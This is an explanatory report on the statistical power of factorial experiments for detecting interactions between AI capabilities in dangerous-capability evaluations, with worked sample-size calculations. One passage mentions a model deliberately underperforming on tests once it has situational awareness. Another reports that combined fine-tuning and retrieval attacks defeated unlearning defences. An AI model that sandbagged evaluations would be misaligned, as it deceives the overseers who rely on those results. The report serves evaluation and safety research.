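# Statistical power for detecting interaction effects between AI capabilities in evaluations

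## Interactions, factorial experiments and statistical power

An interaction effect is the amount by which the effect of one cause changes when a second cause is present. For example, fertiliser may do little for a dry field and a great deal for a watered one, so no single figure for its effect describes both fields. Similarly, a language model may gain little from a tool for running code, little from a memory that lasts between sessions, and a great deal from having both. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities want to find such combinations before a system goes into use, but separate tests of each ability can miss them. Whether a test would find a combination depends on its statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real.

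### An evaluation as an experiment

An evaluation gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, called items, and scores the results. Each attempt at an item is a run. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs of the same item can get different results, and some evaluators run every item several times. In the simplest scoring, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the overall score is the percentage of runs that succeed.

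Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, but the field has mostly reported them by putting the highest score in bold, without checking whether chance could have produced the gap. Miller treats the items in an evaluation as a random sample from an unseen, unlimited pool of similar items. An evaluator wants to know the score on the whole pool. The score on the sampled items is only an estimate of it, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score.

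A factor is anything that experimenters deliberately vary, and its settings are called levels. For example, a code tool might be a factor with the levels "off" and "on". A cell is one combination of levels, such as tool on and memory off. A factorial experiment tests combinations of the levels of two or more factors, and a full factorial experiment runs every cell. AI researchers already run such experiments on agents, which are language models that act in a series of steps instead of answering once. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) switches three tools on and off in an agent that translates mathematics into a computer-checkable language, which makes eight cells. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does the same with planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection, which makes 32 cells.

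### Main effects and interactions

An example with two factors is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an agent attempts a task with many steps, with or without long-term memory and with or without a code tool. The success rates below are hypothetical true rates, so they contain no sampling error.

| | No code tool | Code tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No memory** | 10% | 15% |
| **Memory** | 15% | 40% (mild version: 25%) |

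The agent succeeds 10% of the time with neither memory nor the tool. Adding either one alone raises its success rate by 5 percentage points. If these gains added up, the agent with both would succeed 20% of the time. It actually succeeds 40% of the time, so the interaction is 20 percentage points.

Comparing the tool's effect with and without memory gives the same number. The tool adds 15 − 10 = 5 points without memory and 40 − 15 = 25 points with it. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 25 − 5 = 20 points. Comparing memory's effect with and without the tool also gives 20. In terms of all four cells, the interaction is 40 − 15 − 15 + 10.

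A factor's main effect is the change in the outcome when that factor is switched on, averaged over the levels of the other factor. The tool adds 5 points for an agent without memory and 25 for an agent with memory, so its main effect is 15 points, although neither agent gains 15 points from it. By symmetry, memory's main effect is also 15 points. In the mild version, where the agent with both succeeds 25% of the time, the tool adds 5 points without memory and 10 with it, so each main effect is 7.5 points and the interaction is 5.

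The word "effect" can mean different things in published work. Many regression analyses code "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a factor's coefficient is its effect when the other factor is off. In the example, that coefficient would be 5 points, while the main effect is 15 points.

*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a two-by-two experiment on two feedback channels in a learning agent, fact return and skill return. Out of 600 attempts in each cell, the agent succeeded 358 times with neither channel, 362 with fact return alone, 343 with skill return alone and 379 with both. Skill return therefore lowered success by 2.5 points when fact return was off and raised it by 2.8 points when fact return was on, an estimated interaction of 5.3 points. Because the main effect of skill return is close to zero, an evaluator who looked only at main effects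 would call it useless.

An interaction can also be negative, when two components interfere with each other. Because it is a difference of differences, it can fall well outside the 0 to 100% range of a success rate. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a factorial experiment on the structure of tool-use tasks, reports interactions between pairs of task features that range from about −98 to +49 points in a single family of tasks, depending on the program that controls the agent. For some of those programs, every interaction in that family is exactly zero. All these figures are in percentage points, and the same data can give a different result on another scale.

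### Testing one factor at a time

The traditional way to study several factors is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time, resetting each before changing the next. For the agent, this means running three cells: neither component (10%), memory alone (15%) and the tool alone (15%). The cell with both is never run. Even a million runs in each of the three cells would only estimate those three rates almost perfectly. The fourth could still be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the interaction could be anything from −20 to +80 points. The strong and mild versions of the example would produce the same data as a version with no interaction.

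Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, uses rabbits to show how testing one factor at a time can miss an interaction. A hutch yields eight young when it holds a doe and a buck, but none when it is empty, holds only a doe, or holds only a buck. An experimenter who omits the cell with both rabbits would naturally conclude that does and bucks do not produce young.

Box, a statistician, used a ball bearing experiment to answer people who thought interactions did not matter in industry. Christer Hellstrand, working at the bearing manufacturer SKF, varied three features of a bearing in a full factorial experiment with eight cells. The design of the cage that holds the balls made little difference. Averaged over cage designs, the bearing's relative lifetime was 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with a new heat treatment alone, 23 with a closer fit between the balls and the outer ring alone,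 and 106 with both. Adding the separate gains would have predicted 26. Box argued that manufacturers had missed this fivefold improvement for decades because most engineers had changed one factor at a time.

AI engineers more often work in the other direction, using ablations. They start from the full system, remove one component and rerun the evaluation with everything else fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for working out what each part of an agent contributes. It judges that a sequence of one-factor comparisons is "usually enough" to expose the first claim that the evidence does not support, and suggests factorial experiments for those with the resources to run them. That is sensible advice for an engineer deciding whether a memory system is worth keeping. An ablation at least runs the full system, so it would reveal the 40%.

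The missing cell is now the one with neither component. Removing either memory or the tool lowers the agent's success rate by 25 points. The two drops total 50 points, but the full agent succeeds only 40% of the time, so additive effects would put the agent with neither component at −10%. The evaluator can therefore tell that something is wrong. In the mild version the evaluator can't tell, because the three cells (25%, 15% and 15%) are consistent with no interaction and a 5% success rate for the agent with neither component.

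Running the fourth cell gives each comparison more data from the same total number of runs. With 100 runs in each of four cells, the comparison of tool against no tool uses all 400 runs, 200 on each side, and so does the comparison of memory against no memory. If the evaluator spreads 400 runs over three cells instead, each comparison has about 133 runs on each side.

### Why combinations matter for safety

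Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that completes a certain dangerous task more than 30% of the time. Evaluators test the agent with memory alone and with the code tool alone, and it succeeds 15% of the time in each test. Both results are below the threshold, but a customer who switches on both components has a system that succeeds 40% of the time.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list interactions between capabilities among the gaps in the evidence on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They write that even if everyone agreed on the thresholds at which a model needs mandatory safeguards, it would be hard to judge when a model has crossed one, because capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly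 argues that, in deployment, several moderate abilities may support effective action once someone combines them in a suitable workflow, so an assessment should cover both the abilities and their interaction.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a deliberately small counterexample to prove that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together if some step requires two capabilities at once. Checking components one by one therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. The proof does not establish how often real systems contain such a step, which has to be determined empirically.

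Existing tests provide little evidence on whether capabilities interact. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They concluded that current evaluations treat each property largely in isolation. One of their examples is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. A model may need that awareness before it can reliably underperform on a test on purpose, in which case studying either property alone would provide little evidence about the two together. Uuk and colleagues add that isolated testing could overstate or understate the risk. They also rate each property separately, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

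### Chance error and power

Box remarked that the fivefold gain in bearing life in the SKF experiment needed no statistical test. Success rates on test items are noisier, and most differences between them are smaller. The standard error measures this noise as the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent items with one run each, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If an agent's true success rate is 15%, its measured rate on 200 items has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a measured 15% is compatible with true rates from about 10% to 20%.

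By chance, an evaluation can produce a false positive, which is a finding of an effect that does not exist, or a false negative, which is a failure to find one that does. Researchers conventionally hold the false-positive rate at 5% by calling an effect statistically significant only if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is one minus the false-negative rate, and the usual target is 80%. Reaching that target requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero, because estimates of such an effect scatter around 2.8 and about 80% of them land beyond 1.96.

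The agent with neither component succeeds on 10% of items, and the agent with the code tool alone succeeds on 15%. With 200 items per cell and the two cells treated as independent samples, the standard error of this 5-point difference is about 3.3 points. The evaluation therefore has only a one-in-three chance, roughly, of detecting a tool that raises the success rate by half. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the evaluation would detect with 80% power, is about 10 points, which would double the success rate.

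That calculation involves two cells, whereas an interaction estimate includes the chance errors of four. In the experiment on fact return and skill return, the standard error of the interaction is about 4 points, assuming the attempts are independent. The estimate of 5.3 points is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to +13. These counts do not establish that the two channels reinforce each other, though they may well do so.

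In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power to detect a main effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. Reaching 80% power for the interaction would take 16 times as much data. Without that increase, the study would most likely find "no significant interaction" whether or not the interaction existed, so this result would be weak evidence that the interaction is absent.

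The customary targets of a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate deserve some suspicion for the same reason. They suit fields where researchers worry more about reporting false effects than missing real ones. For a dangerous combination of capabilities, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake, and an evaluation with 80% power still misses one real effect in five.

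## Deciding what to vary and how to measure the combined effect

Evaluators need different experiments to test whether an agent's memory and code tool interact at all, to estimate how large the interaction is, and to test whether an agent with both passes a danger threshold.

Detecting an interaction takes all four cells, with enough runs to detect the smallest interaction that would matter. Estimating its size also takes four cells, but the evaluator should plan for a narrow confidence interval, which is informative whatever the result. Testing whether the combination stays below a threshold takes only the cell with both components. In the mild version of the earlier example, the agent with both components succeeds 25% of the time, and about 600 runs of that cell would give 80% power to show that its success rate is below a 30% threshold. Detecting the 5-point interaction in the same example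 would take about 6,700 runs across the four cells. The single-cell test covers only the combination that the evaluator ran, so whether it can replace interaction estimates depends largely on whether anyone can predict which combinations customers will build.

Medical researchers face the same ambiguity when they test two treatments in one trial. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, point out that "the effect of treatment A" could mean its effect without treatment B, its effect with B, its effect when patients receive B as they usually would, or the effect of A and B together compared with neither. In the strong version of the agent example, the tool adds 5 points without memory, 25 points with it, and 9 points on average if a fifth of customers use memory, whether or not they have the tool. The tool and memory together add 30 points. All four numbers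 are correct, but none of them is the interaction, which is 20 points (25 minus 5).

Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, advise researchers to state their question before they calculate a sample size. They consider testing two treatments efficiently and testing whether the treatments interact to be "generally mutually exclusive" aims, and they note that many trials set up to study an interaction lack the power to do so. The aims conflict mainly because detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than the main effects need. A larger sample is wasteful with patients but often practical with runs of a language model.

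### Stand-ins for a capability

Evaluators cannot assign a model a level of hacking skill or virology knowledge the way researchers in a drug trial assign patients a dose or a placebo. A model acquires its capabilities together during training, and no setting turns one of them off. Evaluators instead vary something they can control and hope that it changes the capability they care about.

Tools and memory are easy to switch on and off, and they are the right factors to vary if a developer wants to know whether customers should be able to combine them. They work less well as stand-ins for a model's own ability to program or remember. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, describe how the surrounding software controls the way a tool is described to the model, whether a malformed tool request is repaired, and which parts of the history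 are kept and in what format. Switching on "memory" therefore changes several things at once, and two evaluators with different memory software are studying different factors.

Retrieval, which means looking up documents and adding them to the model's input, can substitute for knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on the subject, with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, but answering from such a passage tests reading more than expertise. A model that already knows the subject also gains little from the passage, so the condition without retrieval shows how a model performs without knowledge only if the model lacked that knowledge to begin with.

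Prompting takes even less effort. An evaluator can tell a model not to write code, for example, but the model keeps the ability and may use it anyway in some runs. The experiment then measures how well the model follows instructions as well as how well it programs.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can add one capability but also restore another that the evaluator meant to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. If an evaluator uses circuit breaking to suppress one capability and fine-tuning to add another, the cell that should have only the added capability may have both.

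In the same experiments, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on threat-related text, and models with circuit breaking resisted questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. No model, even with both defences, resisted the two attacks combined, so an evaluator who tested one attack at a time would have overestimated the models' resistance.

Circuit breaking is one of several "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a capability from a finished model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning brought the capability back. Rathi and Radford got much better results by removing medical content from the training text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their largest filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on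 biology or other subjects. It predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training against medical text during pretraining, the long first stage of training. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered.

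Filtering training data is the closest thing available to a placebo, but an evaluator has to train a separate model from scratch for each combination of removed capabilities. This is expensive, so these experiments use models much smaller than the ones people worry about. Chance differences between training runs also add noise that more test items can't reduce. And while it is fairly clear which text to delete to remove medical knowledge, there is no obvious set of text to delete to remove a broad ability such as planning.

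Partial removal can leave most of a capability in place. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

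Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training and gains in every domain. The cuts therefore could not remove what K3 already knew, and general improvements in coding probably helped with hacking too. An evaluator who labelled these two versions "hacking" and "no hacking" would be comparing two models that can both hack. K3 would not be a suitable "no hacking" model either. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in joint tests with the UK's AI Security Institute, K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

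### How weak manipulations shrink an interaction

When a manipulation moves a capability less than the evaluator intended, the interaction shrinks faster than the main effects. Let *A* and *B* be a model's levels of two capabilities, and suppose that its success rate is

*a* + *bA* + *cB* + *dAB*.

The last term is the simplest kind of interaction, in which each unit of *A* makes *B* more useful. If the experiment raises *A* by Δ*A* and *B* by Δ*B*, the difference of differences is *d* × Δ*A* × Δ*B*, because the other terms cancel. If both manipulations achieve half the intended change, the interaction is a quarter (½ × ½) of what the evaluator planned for.

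The number of runs needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. An experiment designed to detect a 20-point interaction would therefore need 16 times as many runs if the interaction were only 5 points. A main effect that fell by half would need only four times as many.

W. W. Wittmann raised this problem in a comment on Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, arguing that 16 was too optimistic because participants rarely receive a treatment in full. Gelman's figure assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect. If both manipulations achieve half their intended change, and this halves the main effect, the interaction falls to an eighth of the original main effect. That is a quarter of the reduced main effect, so estimating the interaction takes 64 times the sample size instead of 16.

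Moonshot's cuts would be a very weak manipulation. They achieved 9.5 of the 57.2 points needed to return the model's hacking score to K3's level, or about a sixth. If the interaction is proportional to the hacking score, the experiment would need about 36 times as many runs as planned, even with perfect control of the other factor. If a task instead needs only a certain level of hacking skill, and both versions exceed it, the comparison would show no interaction at any sample size.

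A sensible precaution is to test each capability separately in every cell before the main experiment. Scores on a hacking test should change a lot when the evaluator manipulates hacking ability and hardly at all when they manipulate something else. The evaluator can then choose a sample size based on how much the manipulations actually changed each capability.

### Comparing models that already exist

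Another option is to compare existing models that differ in their capabilities, without manipulating anything. This is weaker still, because capabilities tend to rise together. NIST published scores for seven models on eight benchmarks. The three models that did best on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, also did best on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.88.

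Suppose an evaluator divides these models into the top three and the bottom four on each test. Three models are strong at both, four are weak at both, and none is strong at only one, so two of the four cells are empty. A regression on the raw scores would still estimate an interaction, but when *A* and *B* are nearly equal, *AB* is nearly the same as *A*². The evaluator therefore can't tell an interaction between hacking and software engineering from a success rate that accelerates as models get better at everything.

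Models also differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could explain a gap between them. More test items would make each model's score more precise, but there would still be only seven models. A developer that deliberately holds back one skill can help fill an empty cell. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, but Moonshot says the model remains behind the best closed models at hacking. A single model like this still provides little data for a cell.

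### An interaction on one scale can vanish on another

So far, this report has measured interactions in percentage points, but other scales are possible. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time with neither of two capabilities, 20% with either one alone and 36% with both.

| Scale | Effect of the second capability alone | Its effect when the first is present | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
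| Percentage points | +10 | +16 | +6 points |
| Log-odds | odds × 2.25 | odds × 2.25 | none |
| Ratio of success rates | × 2 | × 1.8 | negative |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, measures effects in log-odds. An analyst who used it here would correctly report no interaction, even though the agent with both capabilities succeeds more often than the 30% expected from adding the separate gains. An analyst who compared ratios would expect 40% and conclude that the capabilities interfere with each other.

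Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, noted that memory researchers measure how often people answer correctly but want to draw conclusions about the information stored in memory, and nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two. He took a hypothetical interaction in the percentage of correct answers and used four plausible curves to convert the percentages to stored information. The interaction stayed the same with two of the curves, disappeared with another, and reversed with the fourth.

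*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so there is no interaction when the outcome is measured as speed, but there is a large one when it is measured as travel time. Finding no interaction on one scale therefore doesn't rule one out on another. Wagenmakers and colleagues also surveyed psychologists, textbooks and published articles 33 years after Loftus's paper and found that the field was still mostly unaware of the problem.

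Some interactions remain under every change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Loftus showed that these are the crossover interactions, in which the second factor reverses the first factor's effect or reduces it to zero. The effect of skill return reversed in the earlier experiment, so if those estimates were exact, no such rescaling could remove the interaction.

The same is true of a failure that happens only when two conditions are both present. But it is hard to establish that a failure never happens otherwise, because zero failures in 200 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. If the true rates were 0.1% with neither condition, 1% with either one alone and 10% with both, each condition would multiply the rate by ten, and there would be no interaction on the ratio scale.

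*Buy three but get only two* gives a rule for this: the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always ambiguous. With the definitions used here, no rescaling can remove an interaction only if it is at least twice as large as one of the main effects. The 20-point interaction between memory and the code tool is too small, because both main effects are 15 points, but in practice it is still fairly convincing. The tool multiplies the odds of success by 1.6 without memory and by 3.8 with it, and the interaction is also positive when measured as a ratio of success rates, so only an unusual scale would make it disappear.

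### Floors, ceilings and the difficulty of the test

Changing the difficulty of the test items can have the same effect as changing the scale. In the table below, each capability always multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, and only the difficulty of the items differs.

| Items | Neither capability | Either one | Both | Interaction in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 2% | 4.4% | 9.4% | +2.6 |
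| Medium | 10% | 20% | 36% | +6.0 |
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 95.3% | −4.7 |

On easy items, the success rate has little room to rise (a ceiling effect). A helpful tool could add at most 9.5 points to the uncut version of K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, but up to 19 points to the released version. This alone could make the interaction between hacking skill and the tool look negative.

A floor effect is the opposite problem, where scores are so low that they can't fall further. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* describes a memory experiment in which 9 of the 20 people in one group scored zero after a week, which may have hidden faster forgetting in that group. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that the exams could not show whether filtering worked.

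The floor can also be higher than chance. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46% on a widely used test of hazardous biology knowledge. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but still chose the longest answer would have scored only about four points lower on the full test. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested their models without showing the options side by side.

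Evaluators should first try out the items in the weakest and strongest cells, and avoid sets on which either cell scores near the floor or ceiling. They also need items about as hard as the harmful task, since the table shows that even the sign of an interaction may differ between easy and hard items.

### Which scale suits a decision about harm

Rohrer and Arslan argue in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that the right scale depends on the decision. In their simulated example, a company tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is larger for remote workers in log-odds and in ratios, but mentoring prevents many more resignations on site. If the company has a limited mentoring budget and wants to keep as many staff as possible, it should mentor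 on-site workers.

Epidemiologists generally favour the additive scale for public health decisions for the same reason. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* explains that this scale shows how many extra cases a health service must handle because two risk factors occur together. If people attempt a harmful task 10,000 times with the agent that succeeds 36% of the time, they succeed 3,600 times. Adding the separate gains would predict 3,000 successes, so the combination accounts for the other 600. Those 600 do the same damage whether or not a logistic regression finds an interaction. Percentage points should therefore usually come first in decisions about safeguards.

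Log-odds are more useful for predicting results on harder items or with a stronger model if the effects on the odds stay roughly constant, which is an assumption to test. An interaction on either scale does not show how two capabilities work together. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* makes the same point about diseases and recommends a layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two exposures. An evaluator can do the same by publishing the success rate and number of runs for each of the four cells, so that readers can calculate the interaction on any scale.

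The evaluator should still choose the main scale before seeing the results. With rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 36%, someone who chose afterwards could report that two capabilities reinforce each other, act independently or interfere, depending on the scale. The threshold question doesn't have this problem, because 36% is above 30% on every scale.

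## Calculating the sample size for two factors

Once an evaluator has chosen the factors, items and scale, the number of runs needed depends on how much results vary from run to run, how large an interaction the evaluator wants to detect, and how much power they want. The calculation is short, but people who do it correctly still disagree about whether interactions are hard to detect, mostly because they mean different things by "interaction" and "main effect".

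### Where the factors of 4 and 16 come from

Suppose an experiment has *N* runs, a quarter of them in each of the four cells. Let *s* be the standard deviation of individual results within a cell. If each result is a success or a failure, *s* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success in that cell, so *s* is at most 0.5.

The main effect of the code tool is the average result of the *N*/2 runs with the tool minus the average of the *N*/2 runs without it. Each average has a variance (the square of its standard error) of 2*s*²/*N*. The two averages are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, 4*s*²/*N*, and the main effect has a standard error of 2*s*/√*N*.

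The interaction combines the averages of all four cells. Each average comes from *N*/4 runs, so its variance is 4*s*²/*N*. The four variances add up to 16*s*²/*N*, so the interaction's standard error is 4*s*/√*N*, twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size.

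Gelman's factor of 16, from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, also assumes an interaction half as large as the main effect. With half the effect and twice the standard error, the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of what it is for the main effect, and making up a factor of 4 in that ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data. (In a 2023 follow-up to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman writes that the ratio is four times higher for the interaction. That is backwards, but his conclusion is right.)

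Gelman's figure of 10% power follows from the same ratio. When the main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, the interaction is only 0.7, so about 10% of its estimates are more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

For any other pair of sizes, the multiple is 4 × (main effect ÷ interaction)². The first three rows of the table are Gelman's cases, which he describes as the effect of a treatment in two groups of people. The last two rows are versions of the agent example, where the treatment is the code tool and the groups are agents without and with memory.

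| Effect in first group | Effect in second group | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed for the interaction, as a multiple of the main effect's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 (mild version) |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 2.25 (strong version) |

Clinical trial planners use the same arithmetic. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) considers a treatment with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 patients in total, and detecting one a quarter that size, 0.15, takes 16 times as many, 10,624. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes a planning rule by Wang and Hung based on the ratio of the interaction to the overall effect. When that ratio is 2, a trial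 large enough to detect the overall effect is generally large enough to detect the interaction too, as in the third row of the table.

The multiple falls below 1 when a factor helps in one condition and hurts in the other, because the two effects partly cancel in the main effect but reinforce each other in the interaction. These crossover interactions, which no change of scale can remove, therefore need the smallest samples to detect, relative to the main effect.

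Gelman chose the figure of 16 for psychology and medicine, where a treatment with a main effect worth reporting usually works in both groups but somewhat better in one. When the effect exists in only one group, he would rather report the two effects separately than average them. The figure may not apply to an agent's components, since a tool may be useless until the agent has some other component.

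### The agent with memory and a code tool

Success rates differ between cells, so a calculation for a real evaluation should use each cell's own variance instead of a common *s*. Let *V* be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells. With *n* runs per cell, the interaction has a standard error of √(*V*/*n*), and the main effect has half that. For 80% power, the interaction must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

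*n* = 2.8² × *V* ÷ (interaction)².

In the strong version of the example, the success rates are 10%, 15%, 15% and 40%, so *V* is 0.09 + 0.1275 + 0.1275 + 0.24 = 0.585. For an interaction of 0.20, *n* is about 115 runs per cell. The formula for the main effect has an extra 4 in the denominator and uses 0.15 in place of 0.20, which gives about 51 runs per cell.

| Version | Effect | Size | Runs per cell for 80% power | Power with 50 runs per cell |
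| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Main effect of the tool | 15 points | 51 | 79% |
| Strong | Interaction | 20 points | 115 | 46% |
| Mild | Main effect of the tool | 7.5 points | 186 | 31% |
| Mild | Interaction | 5 points | 1,670 | 8% |

An evaluator who chooses a sample size to detect the main effect in the strong version would run about 50 attempts per cell, or 200 in all. That experiment would miss the interaction more than half the time, even though the interaction is larger than the main effect. In the mild version, the experiment is nearly useless for detecting the interaction, because its 8% power is barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

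These figures assume that each run is an independent draw from the pool of items. Running every cell on the same items can considerably reduce the number of runs needed, and repeating a few items many times can make the figures too optimistic.

Evaluators often don't know the success rates in advance. The worst case is a rate of 50% in every cell, where *V* is 1 and the standard error of the interaction is 1/√*n*. The minimum detectable interaction is then 2.8/√*n*, which is 40 points with 50 runs per cell, 28 points with 100, 14 points with 400 and about 9 points with 1,000. The minimum is smaller when rates are near 0% or 100%, but those rates have the floor and ceiling problems described in the previous section.

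The calculation also has to use the same scale as the analysis. Part of the interaction disappears in log-odds, the scale logistic regression uses, so the strong version needs about 324 runs per cell instead of 115, and the mild version needs about 8,400 instead of 1,670. An evaluator who plans in percentage points and then reports a logistic regression has much less power than they intended.

Detecting an interaction takes fewer runs than estimating its size precisely. With 115 runs per cell, the 95% confidence interval extends 14 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 20 points would be compatible with true values from 6 to 34 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 900 runs per cell.

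### The claim that factorial designs give equal power

Many statisticians object that interactions are no harder to detect than main effects. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a Cambridge brain research unit, points out that both estimates add two cells and subtract the other two, so they contain the same noise. In its simulation of a two-by-two experiment with 40 participants, power is about 35% for each main effect and for the interaction. Jake Westfall objected similarly in the comments on Gelman's original post, complaining that its title encourages the belief that interactions are inherently hard to detect.

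*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to a 1935 paper by the statistician Frank Yates. He defined the interaction as *half* the difference between a factor's two separate effects, which gives it the same standard error as the main effects. Jerzy Neyman replied that interactions between two factors were "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size. Yates answered that researchers identify interactions over a series of experiments, not in a single one.

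Walwyn and colleagues largely agree with Yates. They conclude that power for interactions is comparable to power for main effects if the two "are anticipated to be of a similar size". This is correct if the interaction is defined, as in Yates, as half the difference of differences. That half equals the main effect only when the full difference of differences is twice the main effect, as in the row of Gelman's table where the multiple is 1.

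The MRC CBU simulation makes the same assumption less visibly. It codes each factor symmetrically around zero, equivalent here to −1 for "off" and +1 for "on", and gives all three regression coefficients the same value. Under this coding, a factor's coefficient is half its main effect, because switching the factor on moves the code by two units. The interaction's coefficient is a quarter of the difference of differences. Equal coefficients therefore imply a difference of differences twice as large as the main effect. The tutorial acknowledges that its result assumes equal coefficients and that theory may predict smaller interactions.

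A simulation by Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, shows what this implies for the four cells. Jones set all three coefficients to 0.5 and calculated the cell averages, which were 0.5 with neither treatment, 0.5 with either one alone and 2.5 with both, so neither treatment had an effect by itself. In 10,001 simulated experiments with nine observations per cell, power was 83% for each main effect and 82% for the interaction. Jones calls this a contrived case that researchers will rarely encounter.

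An interaction in which neither component helps alone may be rare in medicine, but it is one of the cases that safety evaluators most want to find. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time with neither component, 10% with either one alone and 40% with both, then about 45 runs per cell are enough to detect either main effect or the interaction. Factorial experiments work best when a capability needs both components at once. Interactions are harder to detect when each component already helps a little and the combination adds a little more.

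The choice of coding doesn't affect the power to detect an interaction, because it rescales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. Walwyn and colleagues illustrate this with data from 1,310 smokers who were sent text messages meant to strengthen their capability to quit, messages meant to strengthen their opportunity to quit, both kinds or neither. After a month, 41% of those sent neither kind were abstinent, compared with 43% for either kind alone and 31% for both. With −1/+1 coding, the log-odds coefficients were −0.10 and −0.11 for the main effects and −0.14 for the interaction, each with a standard error of 0.058. With 0/1 coding, the interaction's coefficient and standard error both quadrupled, the coefficient to −0.56, so the test gave the same result. The interaction was significant and the main effects were not, because either kind of message alone slightly raised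 abstinence but the two together lowered it.

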